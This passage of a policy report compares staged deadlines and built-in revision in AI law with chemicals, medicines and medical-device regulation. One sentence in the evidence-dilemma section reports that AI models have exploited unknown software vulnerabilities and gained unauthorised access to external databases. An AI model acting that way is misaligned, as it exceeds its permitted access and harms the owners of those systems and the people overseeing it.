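Since then, the EU has amended the Act once, through a July 2026 regulation that National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the Act's first substantive amendment. It was quick by EU standards. The amendment entered into force six months after the EU's data protection bodies gave their opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026, while the original Act took 40 months from proposal to entry into force. But legislators were working against the August deadline, and much of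 the amendment gave companies relief. A proposal to add heavy new duties for frontier models would probably move more slowly.

Uuk's better evidence is that the legislators deliberately left much of the detail of the GPAI duties to a code of practice and created bodies that can keep learning after the law was adopted. By July 2026 the AI Office had more than 125 staff. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it and can alert it to systemic risks. But, as Uuk says, nobody can judge these arrangements until the Commission has used its enforcement powers.

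### Why some want revision built in

Some scholars think AI should be regulated only by rules that can be revised. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) base this view on the study of complex systems, such as insect colonies and financial markets. The many parts of such a system interact in ways that make the behaviour of the whole hard to infer from the parts. Small changes can have large effects, and a failure in one part can spread through everything connected to it.

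They see the same features in AI. OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, was similar in structure to earlier models but larger, and it could learn a new task from a few examples. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's training error will fall as the model grows, but they cannot reliably predict which abilities will appear. If so, legislators cannot write a rule for each ability in advance, and they need rules they can revise as they learn more.

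Kolt and colleagues also argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken with time, even as the evidence improves. Border closures, for example, work best before a disease has spread, when governments know least about it. Delay can cause harm that compounds, whereas the burdens of early action tend to grow steadily. Kolt and colleagues would therefore let regulators tighten a safety standard based on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail, without waiting for the final report.

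This reasoning counts against long transitions only for some kinds of AI. Kolt and colleagues treat how connected systems are as a central consideration. A flaw in software that runs a power grid could spread quickly to other networks. Harm from a biased hiring tool seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of employers that use it, unless many rival tools rely on the same underlying model. By this logic, the EU was right to bring forward the duties on general-purpose models, and the delay for stand-alone high-risk systems is less dangerous than it looks.

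Kolt and colleagues compared four existing frameworks and found that each included some way to revise it. The AI Act is hard to amend as a whole but has several routes for updating its details. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was much easier to change, which also made it easy for President Trump to revoke in January 2025. None of the four specifies what information should lead to a change. It is unclear, for instance, what the EU would have to learn before it added a use to its high-risk list.

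Kolt and colleagues think this vagueness may be an advantage, because no list of triggers can cover every possibility. But Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at MIT, said at the IRGC conference that regulators often need clearly defined trigger events before the public will accept a reform. Thibault Schrepel's proposal to write triggers for revision into the AI Act is closer to Oye's position.

### Planned adaptation in American regulation

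McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, studied how often governments update their rules. They looked for US federal programmes in which the government had committed in advance to re-examining a policy from scratch and had made a systematic effort to gather new facts for that purpose.

McCray and colleagues collected 32 reported initiatives, and only five passed. They ruled out more than half because they could not confirm that the agency had carried out the initiative or because it involved no substantive change to rules. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some of the rest changed rules without gathering new evidence. In others, officials gathered evidence and did nothing with it. The federal road safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no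 case in which it had used them to adjust a rule.

The five that passed dealt with air pollution, aviation safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal feed. The air pollution programme is the most developed. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research, outside experts check the summary, and policy officials decide whether to change the standard. For airborne particles, Congress also paid for research aimed at the coming reviews. As a result, the EPA moved from measuring all suspended particles to measuring those under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, which studies had linked more closely to illness.

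The EPA often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to act. Even so, the legal duty to review led it to complete reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. Five years would be far too long between reviews of a test for dangerous AI capabilities, because models improve so much within a single year.

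Aviation safety reviews follow events rather than a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil air accident and also studies near misses. It sends recommendations to the authorities that make the rules, which have adopted over 80% of them across all forms of transport. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft failed in flight and critics accused the aviation regulator, among others, of resisting the board's advice. In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide whether to change the rule. The AI Act's scientific panel and AI Office divide the work in a similar way, although the panel only advises.

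Planned adaptation is rare because regulators seldom want it. McCray and colleagues found that no agency had promoted it enthusiastically. Officials worried about looking indecisive, and some said they had no money to re-examine old rules while they were still writing new ones. Where agencies did practice it, the push had come from outside, in several cases from Congress. This suggests that legislators should write the review into AI statutes and pay for the research, because regulators are unlikely to do so on their own initiative.

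### The evidence dilemma

All these proposals respond to the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting while society stays exposed to harm. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that acting too early risks "entrenching ineffective policies". The danger of waiting has become more concrete in the year since SB 53 passed, as models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases.

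The word "entrenching" matters because a bad early rule does lasting damage only if it stays in force. Reliable revision would make early action less risky but would not reduce the harm from waiting, so anyone who believes revision works should favour earlier duties. Those who doubt it, as Dickinson and Frazier do, have more reason to wait.

Legislators can also try to produce the missing evidence. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 noted critics' complaint that the evidence was still too limited to justify regulation, then invoked the same dilemma. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the law lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the means to check what they say. Delay alone produces no such evidence, so a transition period helps with the dilemma only if somebody is testing, reporting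 or writing standards in the meantime.

SB 53 comes fairly close to planned adaptation because it combines incident reports with a yearly review of its definitions. But California risks repeating the road safety agency's experience of collecting good information that never changes a rule.

### What remains in dispute

Critics of long transitions, defenders of staging and advocates of built-in revision all agree that AI changes quickly. Much of their disagreement is about how laws work in practice, including whether staged deadlines hold. Defenders assume that institutions will use the time they get. The EU's record so far is mixed. The GPAI duties applied on schedule in August 2025, but the accompanying code of practice came out on 10 July, when legislators had wanted it by 2 May, according to the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The high-risk deadline itself was postponed. If dates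 usually slip, real transitions are longer than the ones written into law, and companies that prepared early have wasted money.

It is also unclear whether broad duties age better than numerical thresholds. A duty to have adequate safeguards does not go out of date as a compute threshold can, but someone must keep deciding what counts as adequate. The guidance that defines it may go out of date instead, at least in part, and this is harder to see than an outdated statute.

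Advocates of revision rely on secondary rules, which an authority makes under powers given by a statute. They expect these rules to change faster than legislation, but in the two examples here the legislation changed faster. The EPA repeatedly missed a five-year deadline for reviewing rules it could change itself, while the EU amended a statute within about six months of the data protection bodies' opinion. Neither example is typical, and the air pollution reviews involved far more scientific work than a change of dates.

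Of the drawbacks of revising rules, lost certainty is the hardest to judge. Morgan told the IRGC conference that industry had reacted against adaptive rules for carbon capture because it believed they threatened the stability it needed to plan. Oye added that companies fear revisions will only ever make rules stricter. McCray and colleagues speculate that firms would rather live with a poor rule than a changing one. A review on a known date is easier to plan for than a sudden amendment, so some planned change could even increase certainty. The effect also depends on who has to comply. Frontier developers already rebuild their products every few months and can probably adapt to yearly rule changes, but a hospital that expects to use the same diagnostic system for ten years would find it much harder.

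## What staged deadlines did in chemicals regulation

Legislators have used staged deadlines in chemicals regulation for decades, so it is easier to judge there whether such deadlines hold. Tens of thousands of substances were on sale in Europe and America before any law required companies to show that they were safe, and no authority could examine them all at once. The EU's main chemicals law gave companies fixed deadlines, while the United States exempted old chemicals indefinitely. The EU's review of biocides has repeatedly missed its deadlines. The treaty that protects the ozone layer allowed governments to bring deadlines forward.

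### REACH kept its dates but got poor data

REACH, the EU regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, entered into force on 1 June 2007. Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) by submitting a dossier on the substance's hazards and safe use. The company cannot legally sell the substance without registering it. For substances already on the market, legislators set three deadlines over eleven years. The first deadline covered substances made or imported in the largest volumes, as well as some of the most hazardous substances even at low volumes.

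The table combines rounded figures from an ECHA presentation, the 2013 count from *2923 more chemicals registered by industry under REACH*, and the final deadline's results from ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018).

| Deadline | Yearly volume per company | Dossiers | Substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more, and some hazardous substances below that | about 20,000 | about 3,400 |
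| 31 May 2013 | 100 to 1,000 tonnes | about 9,000 | 2,923 more |
| 31 May 2018 | 1 to 100 tonnes | 33,363 | 10,708 in completed registrations, 7,462 of them for the first time |

*Registration post 2018* (Braunschweiler, 2018) reports that ECHA's database held 88,319 registrations for 21,551 substances after the last deadline. These totals include substances that were new to the market. *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (ICIS, 2018) reports that ECHA had expected 90,000 registrations, which was close to the actual number, but 30,000 substances. Companies may have stopped selling some substances to avoid the cost of registering them, or the forecast may simply have been too high.

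Legislators never moved the three deadlines. ECHA gave some companies longer to complete their dossiers, but they still had to submit what they had by the deadline. In 2018 it accepted 576 applications for special treatment, 562 of them because test data were not ready. When standards under the AI Act were late, the EU instead postponed the high-risk rules for every company, including any that could have complied on time.

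The dossiers were often poor, however. ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH* (2018) reports that by the end of 2017 the agency had found at least one gap in 69% of the 1,350 dossiers it had checked for substances above 1,000 tonnes a year, and in 77% of the 430 it had checked for substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Many of the gaps were in tests for serious harm, such as damage to a developing foetus. These rates overstate the problem because ECHA had mostly picked dossiers it suspected of having gaps.

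The German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, assessed individual data entries, each covering one property of a substance. Its *REACH Compliance* (2020) found that, on average, 24% of entries failed the requirements, 45% met them, and 31% were too complex to settle within the project. The two sets of results are compatible, since a dossier contains many entries and one failure is enough to make it deficient. If each entry independently had a 24% chance of failing, about three-quarters of dossiers with five entries would have at least one failure.

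Checks improved the data, but slowly. When ECHA followed up data gaps and proposed tests in 2017, the information now met the requirements in 85% of cases. But companies typically had two or three years to supply new studies, so ECHA did not expect to assess most of the results of its 2015 strategy until 2019, nine years after the first registration deadline. Across all volumes, ECHA had checked fewer than 5% of dossiers by the end of 2017.

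Companies must also update a dossier "without undue delay" when they learn of new risks or uses. ECHA's director, Bjorn Hansen, wrote in 2018 that companies had never updated a large part of the dossiers and questioned whether they had enough incentive to do so. The problem persists, as SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) notes in its account of ECHA's latest review.

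A regulator can easily see whether a company filed a document on time, but judging its quality takes expertise and money. California's SB 53 and the other state AI laws also rely on documents that companies write about their own products, so they could produce the same result, with every framework published by the deadline but many lacking substance. The state laws cover far fewer companies than REACH, though, so a properly staffed office could read every framework.

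### A revision that never came

The European Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH. According to a 2026 document from the Council of the European Union, the revision was supposed to make dossiers more compliant, identify hazardous substances better and simplify the rules for restricting them. The Commission postponed its proposal several times, and in September 2025 its internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a draft.

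On 27 April 2026 Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a full revision of REACH. She argued that reopening REACH was wrong when companies needed legal certainty, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Commission would instead simplify the rules through committees of national experts, as SCI's *EU REACH regulation* reports. The German chemical industry association welcomed the decision. A month earlier, Weizman had described the committee plan as a way to exclude Parliament from the reform in *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules* (2026).

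While the revision of REACH stalled, the Commission kept restricting hazardous substances under the existing regulation. It adopted 11 restrictions between 2022 and July 2026, and six more were in the final stages of evaluation, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). The Commission could add restrictions without reopening the regulation, but changing the basic duties required a new law.

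For legislators who hope to strengthen an AI law later, the failed revision of REACH is probably a better guide than the AI Act's quick amendment in 2026. It suggests they should include the power to tighten requirements in the original law, because they may not be able to add it later.

### The chemicals that American law exempted

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep making and selling about 62,000 existing chemicals without first showing that they were safe. Manufacturers had to notify the EPA 90 days before starting to produce a new chemical. To restrict an existing one, the EPA had to prove that it posed an unreasonable risk and then choose the least burdensome way to control it. Congress set no deadline for the agency to review the 62,000 existing chemicals.

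Asbestos, a mineral known to cause cancer, became the main test of these powers. After about a decade of work, the EPA issued a rule in 1989 that would have banned almost all asbestos products in three stages, in 1990, 1993 and 1996. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but found that the EPA had not properly considered less burdensome options than a ban. The EPA did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under that provision before Congress changed the law.

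In 2016, Congress removed the least-burdensome test and gave the EPA deadlines. The agency had to start evaluating ten chemicals within six months and have at least twenty high-priority chemicals under evaluation within three and a half years. Each evaluation must take no more than three years, or three and a half with an extension. If the EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it normally has two more years to issue a final rule.

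Even if the EPA met every deadline, twenty evaluations every three years would cover only about 330 of the 62,000 chemicals in half a century. Many of the 62,000 are probably harmless or no longer in use, but at this pace, which chemicals the EPA evaluates matters more than how long it is allowed to take on each one.

Asbestos was among the first ten chemicals the EPA evaluated. The agency began in December 2016 and finished the part on chrysotile, the only type still imported, in December 2020, about six months after the extended deadline. In March 2024 it issued what the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization's *Follow ADAO to Court* (2026) calls the first risk management rule for asbestos under the amended Act. The rule prohibits the manufacture, import, processing, distribution and commercial use of chrysotile, on dates that vary by product. Plants that make chlorine with asbestos diaphragms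 have five to twelve years to convert, so the last could still be using asbestos in 2036, sixty years after Congress passed the original Act.

In June 2025, under a new administration, the EPA told the court hearing a challenge to the rule that it planned to reconsider parts of the rule, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The agency later dropped the plan and said it would consider issuing guidance instead, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal*.

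The Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the 1989 rule, heard the case on 1 June 2026. Industry lawyers said the EPA had gone too far, and health groups and unions said it had not gone far enough. The judges asked only whether any of the challengers had the right to sue, and they appeared ready to side with the EPA, according to Borst (2026) in *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*. The court asked for evidence that the rule had injured the challengers (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Seeks Standing Evidence in EPA's Asbestos Case*, 2026). A ruling that they had no right to sue would leave the rule in place without settling how far the EPA's new powers reach.

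The EPA is also rewriting its evaluation procedure. It has proposed dropping the Biden administration's "whole chemical" approach, so that an evaluation could leave out some uses and exposures, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026). The agency can therefore change how much an evaluation must cover, even when a statute sets the deadline for finishing it.

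The AI Act's exemption for older high-risk systems resembles the American exemption for chemicals. That exemption lasted because the regulator had to build a case against each substance, while companies could continue as before. The AI Act's exemption may not last as long, because a significant change to a system's design ends it. But this gives a provider that wants to keep the exemption a reason not to improve its system.

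### The biocides review, now twenty years late

Biocides are products such as disinfectants, wood preservatives and rat poisons. In May 2000 the EU began a programme to examine every active substance already used in them. The programme was due to end on 14 May 2010, but the deadline is now 31 December 2030.

The EU first extended the programme through ordinary legislation, when the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/107/EC* (2009) moved the end date to May 2014. Its preamble warned that a much longer extension "might work against intensifying the efforts" to finish on time, and the directive allowed a further extension of at most two years. But in 2012 the EU replaced the underlying law with a regulation that let the Commission extend the programme by delegated act, without the two-year limit.

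The European Commission has used this power twice. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 736/2013* (2013) extended the programme by more than ten years, to the end of 2024, because the Commission estimated that the work would take that long. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1398* (2024) added another six years. These two delegated acts account for about four-fifths of the total delay.

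In its draft of the latest extension, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 528/2012* (2023), the European Commission described what went wrong. To finish by 2024, ECHA had to adopt 50 opinions a year. It almost reached that rate in 2016 but then slowed. Most national authorities missed their deadlines for submitting assessments, mainly because they lacked staff and money, and applicants were late with data. The Commission wrote to ministers and offered €10 million in grants to the authorities responsible for biocides and pesticides, but saw no significant improvement.

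New science also slowed the review. The 2012 regulation required the Commission to set criteria by December 2013 for identifying endocrine disruptors, which interfere with the body's hormones. The Commission adopted them in September 2017, nearly four years late, and they applied from June 2018. Assessors then had to ask for new data on substances they had been examining for years. The criteria made the review more useful but less likely to finish on time. AI regulators will face the same trade-off whenever a better safety test appears halfway through an assessment, which will happen far more often than it does with chemicals.

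The programme was only 46% complete in October 2023. By September 2025 it had reached 51%, according to Commission data quoted by PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides. If the two figures are comparable, the review is advancing by about two and a half percentage points a year and at that rate would finish in the 2040s. Meanwhile, products containing unreviewed substances stay on sale under national rules. Companies submitted most of their applications between 2004 and 2008, so some will be more than 25 years old by the 2030 deadline.

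Moving one date can also mean moving others. Companies that paid for safety studies had exclusive rights to the data until the end of 2025, because legislators had assumed the review would be over by then. In 2026 the EU extended this protection to 2030 for substances still under review in June 2018. Because the rights had already lapsed, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/… amending Regulation (EU) No 528/2012* (2026) lets data owners claim compensation from some competitors that benefited during the gap.

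REACH's deadlines probably held because a company that missed one lost the right to sell. In the biocides review, the authorities had to meet the deadline, and companies could keep selling while they waited. The AI Act's high-risk rules are somewhat like the biocides review, because they depended on standards bodies and national authorities that were running late, and the delay does companies little harm. The GPAI duties are more like REACH registration, because the developer itself has to act.

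### Dates that governments could bring forward

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that destroy the ozone layer, has the best record of changing a timetable to follow the evidence. Its main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Governments first agreed to halve production and consumption from 1986 levels. Over the next five years they replaced the cut with a complete phase-out and then brought the deadline forward.

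| Agreed at | Cuts in CFCs from 1986 levels, for developed countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20% from 1993, 50% from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996, except for essential uses |

Each country usually has to ratify a change to a treaty, which can take years, and those that don't ratify are not bound. The Protocol's negotiators created a faster procedure, called an adjustment, for substances already on the treaty's lists. A government's proposal must reach the others at least six months before they meet. If every effort to reach consensus fails, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds majority. Since an amendment agreed in London, that majority must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The decision binds every party and takes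 effect six months after formal notification, without ratification.

The London meeting of June 1990 shows that changing existing deadlines was faster than adding new substances. Governments adopted the tighter CFC dates as an adjustment, which took effect in March 1991. They also added new substances, including the solvent carbon tetrachloride, but that required an amendment. It entered into force in August 1992, seventeen months after the adjustment, and only for countries that had ratified it.

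The Protocol also requires governments to have expert panels assess the science, technology and economics at least every four years, and to base adjustments on what the panels find. As scientists linked CFCs more firmly to the Antarctic ozone hole, governments had an agreed way to act on the evidence. It helped that a few companies made most CFCs and that substitutes were becoming available. Developing countries had an extra ten years, which made the stricter dates easier for them to accept.

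The biocides review and the Montreal Protocol both let officials or governments change a date without passing a new law or treaty. The Commission used this power to postpone deadlines in the biocides review when the work was late, while the parties to the Protocol brought deadlines forward when expert assessments showed that the existing cuts were too weak. A quick procedure doesn't determine which way dates will move, so an AI law with a similar power would need a scheduled review of the evidence and a rule that allows regulators to bring duties forward as well as postpone them.

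### Regrettable substitution

Even a well-timed rule can fail if companies replace a restricted chemical with a similar one that the rule does not cover. Toxicologists call this regrettable substitution when the replacement turns out to be harmful too.

Bisphenol A (BPA), which can disrupt hormones, was once common in the coating of till receipts. In December 2016 the EU adopted a restriction on BPA in such paper, effective from January 2020. Some manufacturers switched to bisphenol S (BPS), a chemically similar compound. EU regulators had expected the switch and suspected that BPS might have similar effects, but the restriction covered only BPA. In January 2023 the European Chemicals Agency identified BPS as a substance of very high concern because it can harm reproduction and disrupt hormones. The three-year transition gave manufacturers time to stop using BPA, but regulators did not use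 that time to extend the restriction to BPS.

The Montreal Protocol had the same problem on a larger scale. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Protocol's fast adjustment procedure can change the timing of rules for substances already on the treaty's lists, but it cannot add new substances. Governments therefore needed the Kigali Amendment to control HFCs. They agreed to it in 2016, seven years after the first proposals, and it entered into force in 2019.

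Regulators have responded by covering groups of chemicals at once. By 2017 ECHA was shifting its screening from single substances towards groups. The EU's 2024 rules on food packaging ban BPA and restrict other bisphenols formally classified as having certain serious hazards. The rules stop manufacturers from switching to another classified bisphenol, but manufacturers can still use one that nobody has tested properly.

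AI developers can make a similar substitution under a training-compute threshold by training a smaller model and using more computing power when it answers questions. They may not be trying to avoid regulation, just as some makers of receipt paper probably believed that BPS was safer. A rule based on what a model can do would work like a restriction on a hazardous property, if regulators can measure the capability reliably.

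### Where the chemicals analogy fails

Most registered substances don't change during a transition period. Companies submitted 214 registrations for ethanol at REACH's 2018 deadline, and it was chemically the same ethanol they had sold in 2007. A sound toxicity study from 2010 still applies to it. A 2024 safety evaluation of an AI model is much less informative about the model the same company sells in 2026, even if the product's name has hardly changed. Chemicals regulators can therefore use a long transition to gather evidence that stays useful, but much of the evidence AI regulators gather loses its value before the duty applies.

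Companies found new uses for chemicals and scientists found new hazards, but companies left many dossiers out of date. If companies neglected records about substances that do not change, AI regulators should not expect documents about models to stay current unless developers have a strict duty to revise them. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a new transparency report with each new frontier model.

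AI is easier to regulate than chemicals in some ways. ECHA selected dossiers to check from more than 42,000, but only a few companies train frontier models, so an adequately funded regulator could examine every major release. Developers also withdraw most models within a few years, whereas asbestos can stay in a building for decades. An exemption for old models therefore tends to expire on its own, unless the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy.

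The Montreal Protocol is the hardest of these cases to copy for AI. Governments knew which substances they wanted to eliminate and could measure them in tonnes, so bringing a deadline forward meant changing a number and a date. Training compute is the nearest equivalent for AI, but a much less stable measure of risk. A tonne of CFCs did as much damage to the ozone layer in 1996 as in 1987, while the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model each year as developers improve their methods.

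## What staged deadlines did in medicines and medical devices

Like AI regulators, medicines regulators have to judge evidence about each product, and they seldom have anything as easy to measure as a tonne of CFCs. Judging that evidence takes experts, data systems and testing bodies. Two American and two European laws gave regulators and companies several years to get these ready, but none of the four kept to its timetable.

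### Proving that old medicines work

Until 1962, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only that a new drug was safe before selling it in the United States. In October 1962, Congress began to also require "substantial evidence" that the drug works, from well-controlled studies by qualified experts. The new rule also covered drugs that the FDA had approved as safe since 1938, but Congress gave those drugs a two-year grace period, until October 1964.

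FDA had not reviewed the drugs by then. In 1964 it ordered manufacturers to report on their approved drugs, but the companies did not comply and their trade association sued, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972). The review began only in 1966, when a new commissioner, James Goddard, asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the evidence. The Academy was to evaluate between 3,000 and 4,000 drugs, according to its *Organized Collections*.

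The Academy's thirty panels of six experts quickly reviewed about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses, and sent in their last report in April 1969. They found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

FDA then had to turn the reports into decisions, a much slower process it called Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI). It evaluated each report before releasing it. Manufacturers then had another 12 months to find better evidence for a drug FDA rated "probably effective", six months for one rated "possibly effective", and 30 days for one that lacked substantial evidence. They could keep selling the drugs in the meantime. FDA's commissioner told the court in 1970 that the agency would publish all its findings by July 1971, but in February 1972 it still had 814 reports to evaluate.

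The American Public Health Association, which represents public health professionals, sued to make FDA act faster and won in August 1972. Judge Bryant ruled that FDA had to start withdrawing a drug once it concluded that the evidence was lacking. For many drugs, FDA had offered a hearing, received no request within the 30 days allowed, and still left the product on sale. Bryant accepted that manufacturers needed time to adapt, but held that Congress had already given them two years and that FDA could not extend the grace period "far beyond that envisioned by the statute". He decided that the court should set FDA a deadline for finishing the review.

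By 1984 FDA had completed 98% of the programme and found about a third of the drugs ineffective. It needed the courts' support to get that far. When manufacturers challenged its shortened procedure for removing drugs, the Supreme Court upheld the procedure, as *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* explains. The 1972 ruling probably helped too, although the review took another twelve years.

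The last 2% has taken more than forty years so far. FDA's *Certain Drugs Containing Fluoxymesterone and Ethinyl Estradiol* (1976) offered a hearing to the makers of some drugs that combine oestrogens and androgens. *Certain Estrogen-Androgen Combination Drugs* (2003) renewed the offer, and two makers of tablets for menopausal symptoms asked for a hearing. In 2011 FDA wrote to ask both whether they still wanted one. One withdrew its request that year. The other, Syntho, withdrew its request only in August 2025, after a further letter, according to Lachman Consultants' *After 50 Years FDA Finalizes DESI Notice* (2026). FDA published its final decision against the drugs on 27 May 2026, to take effect 30 days later.

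Even then, FDA postponed the date twice, first to 24 September and then to 4 November 2026, to consider objections from interested parties. The regulatory tracker PRIA lists the second postponement notice among the related documents on its page *KISUNLA Gets FDA Nod for Patent Extension Timeline* (2025).

FDA policy helps explain why some DESI proceedings have stayed open so long. A drug can stay on the market while its proceeding is open, and FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* still lists five open proceedings, one of them on amphetamines. According to FDA's *Marketed Unapproved Drugs* (2011), in virtually all the proceedings still open that year, the agency had already made an initial finding that the drugs lacked substantial evidence, and the manufacturers had asked for a hearing. Manufacturers in that position had good reason to request a hearing but no reason to speed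 it up. The arrangement also kept out competitors. Lachman Consultants recall that it was awkward to explain why two firms could sell the hormone tablets while FDA refused to accept applications for generic versions.

Congress also wrote an exemption into the 1962 law for certain older drugs whose composition and labelling had not changed. Courts interpreted it narrowly, and FDA believes that very few drugs qualify, because manufacturers have usually changed the formulation, the strength or the intended patients since. The exemption kept far fewer unproven drugs on sale than slow enforcement did. The AI Act's exemption for older high-risk systems could likewise shrink as providers update their designs.

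FDA handled non-prescription drugs separately. The Academy had looked at a sample of 420 and found only a quarter of them effective. There were hundreds of thousands of such products, so in 1972 FDA began to review them by active ingredient. This sensibly reduced the work, but the review was still slow. In *Cutler v. Hayes* (1987), the D.C. Circuit described the progress as sluggish at best and told a lower court to reconsider whether the delay was unreasonable. But it allowed FDA to take no action against ineffective drugs until the review ended, because an agency with limited money could reasonably deal with dangerous ones first.

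### Tracing every package

Congress passed the Drug Supply Chain Security Act in November 2013 to keep counterfeit, stolen and contaminated medicines out of American pharmacies. The Act had a much more detailed timetable. By 27 November 2023, companies had to be able to trace prescription medicines electronically, package by package, each time they changed hands.

Congress divided the work into stages over ten years. From 2015, companies had to pass on records for each batch they sold. Barcode requirements followed, with each group's deadline coming after its suppliers'. Manufacturers had to put a barcode with a unique serial number on each package from November 2017, and repackagers had to do so a year later. Wholesalers could trade only in coded packages from 2019, and pharmacies from 2020.

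The early stages slipped a little. FDA did not enforce the serial-number rule until November 2018, and it postponed enforcement of the wholesalers' duty to verify returned packages, first from 2019 to 2020 and then to 2023. The application dates in the statute did not change in either case.

The last stage slipped more. In August 2023, three months before the deadline, FDA announced that it would not enforce the package-level requirements for another year, which it called a stabilisation period. In October 2024 it exempted companies that had connected their data systems with those of their trading partners, or had documented their efforts to do so. The exemptions lasted until 27 May 2025 for manufacturers, 27 August for wholesalers and 27 November for larger pharmacies. FDA had already given pharmacies with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians until 27 November 2026, three years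 after the date in the statute.

Printing a code on a box had been easier than tracing, because a manufacturer could do it alone. Tracing works only if the seller's data reach the buyer and match the goods. A wholesaler that receives genuine medicine with a faulty data file may have to set the medicine aside. With thousands of companies connecting at once, FDA feared that patients would not get their medicines. Trade associations for wholesalers and pharmacies had asked for more time, and the problem they described was real.

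FDA was also late. Congress had told it to issue national licensing standards for wholesalers by November 2015, but it did not even propose them until February 2022.

### A start date that waited for a website

The EU set no fixed start date for its Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014. Under the directive that the regulation replaced, a company or university that wanted to run a trial in several countries had to apply to each one separately. Applications fell by a quarter between 2007 and 2011, and the European Commission partly blamed the directive. The new law allowed a single application through an online portal, and the countries would then assess it together.

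Nobody could comply without the portal, so legislators made the start of the law depend on it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had to build the portal and a database and have both independently audited. If the audit found them fully functional, EMA's management board would inform the Commission, which would publish a notice once it was satisfied that they were. The regulation would apply six months after the notice, but no earlier than 28 May 2016.

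The regulation entered into force in June 2014. By the end of 2015 EMA expected it to apply from October 2018. In 2017 the agency reported technical difficulties with the software and moved the date to 2019, which it also missed. Brexit made the work harder, because EMA had to move from London to Amsterdam in 2019 and lost staff. The board confirmed in April 2021 that the system worked, and the Commission published its notice on 31 July. The regulation applied from 31 January 2022, five years and eight months after the earliest possible date.

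For one year after that, sponsors could still start new trials under the old directive, and they had until 31 January 2025 to move continuing trials to the new system.

As legislators wanted, the trigger meant that no sponsor ever had a legal duty to use a portal that did not exist. Parliament and Council also never had to pass an amendment to change the date. But they had set no final deadline, so the delay never forced anyone to act. The trigger also held back parts of the law that depended less on the software, such as lighter rules for trials that add little risk to a patient's normal treatment. The portal was not easy to use even after it passed its audit, and sponsors and national authorities found many faults in its first year.

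### Too few bodies to certify medical devices

The EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation in April 2017, after a scandal over a French company that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The regulation required stronger clinical evidence and closer monitoring of devices on sale. It was due to apply from 26 May 2020, but in April 2020 Parliament and Council postponed it to May 2021 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals badly needed equipment and manufacturers were struggling to supply it.

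The longer delay applied to devices already on the market. In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies, rather than a central agency, certify all but the lowest-risk devices, under government supervision. The scandal had exposed weak checks by some of these bodies, so legislators required them all to requalify under stricter rules. The first did so in January 2019. When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, about 20 had qualified, compared with more than 50 under the old directives.

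Manufacturers with certificates under those directives could rely on them until May 2024 at the latest. When the Commission proposed an extension, it reported that notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation by October 2022 and issued 1,990 certificates. They expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, when more than 20,000 old certificates would have expired. New certificates do not always replace old ones one for one, but the gap was too wide for that to explain it.

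Manufacturers shared the blame with the notified bodies. Many had not applied for certification, even though it often took 13 to 18 months, and some applications were incomplete. By the winter of 2022, who was at fault hardly mattered, because hospitals were about to lose devices they used every day.

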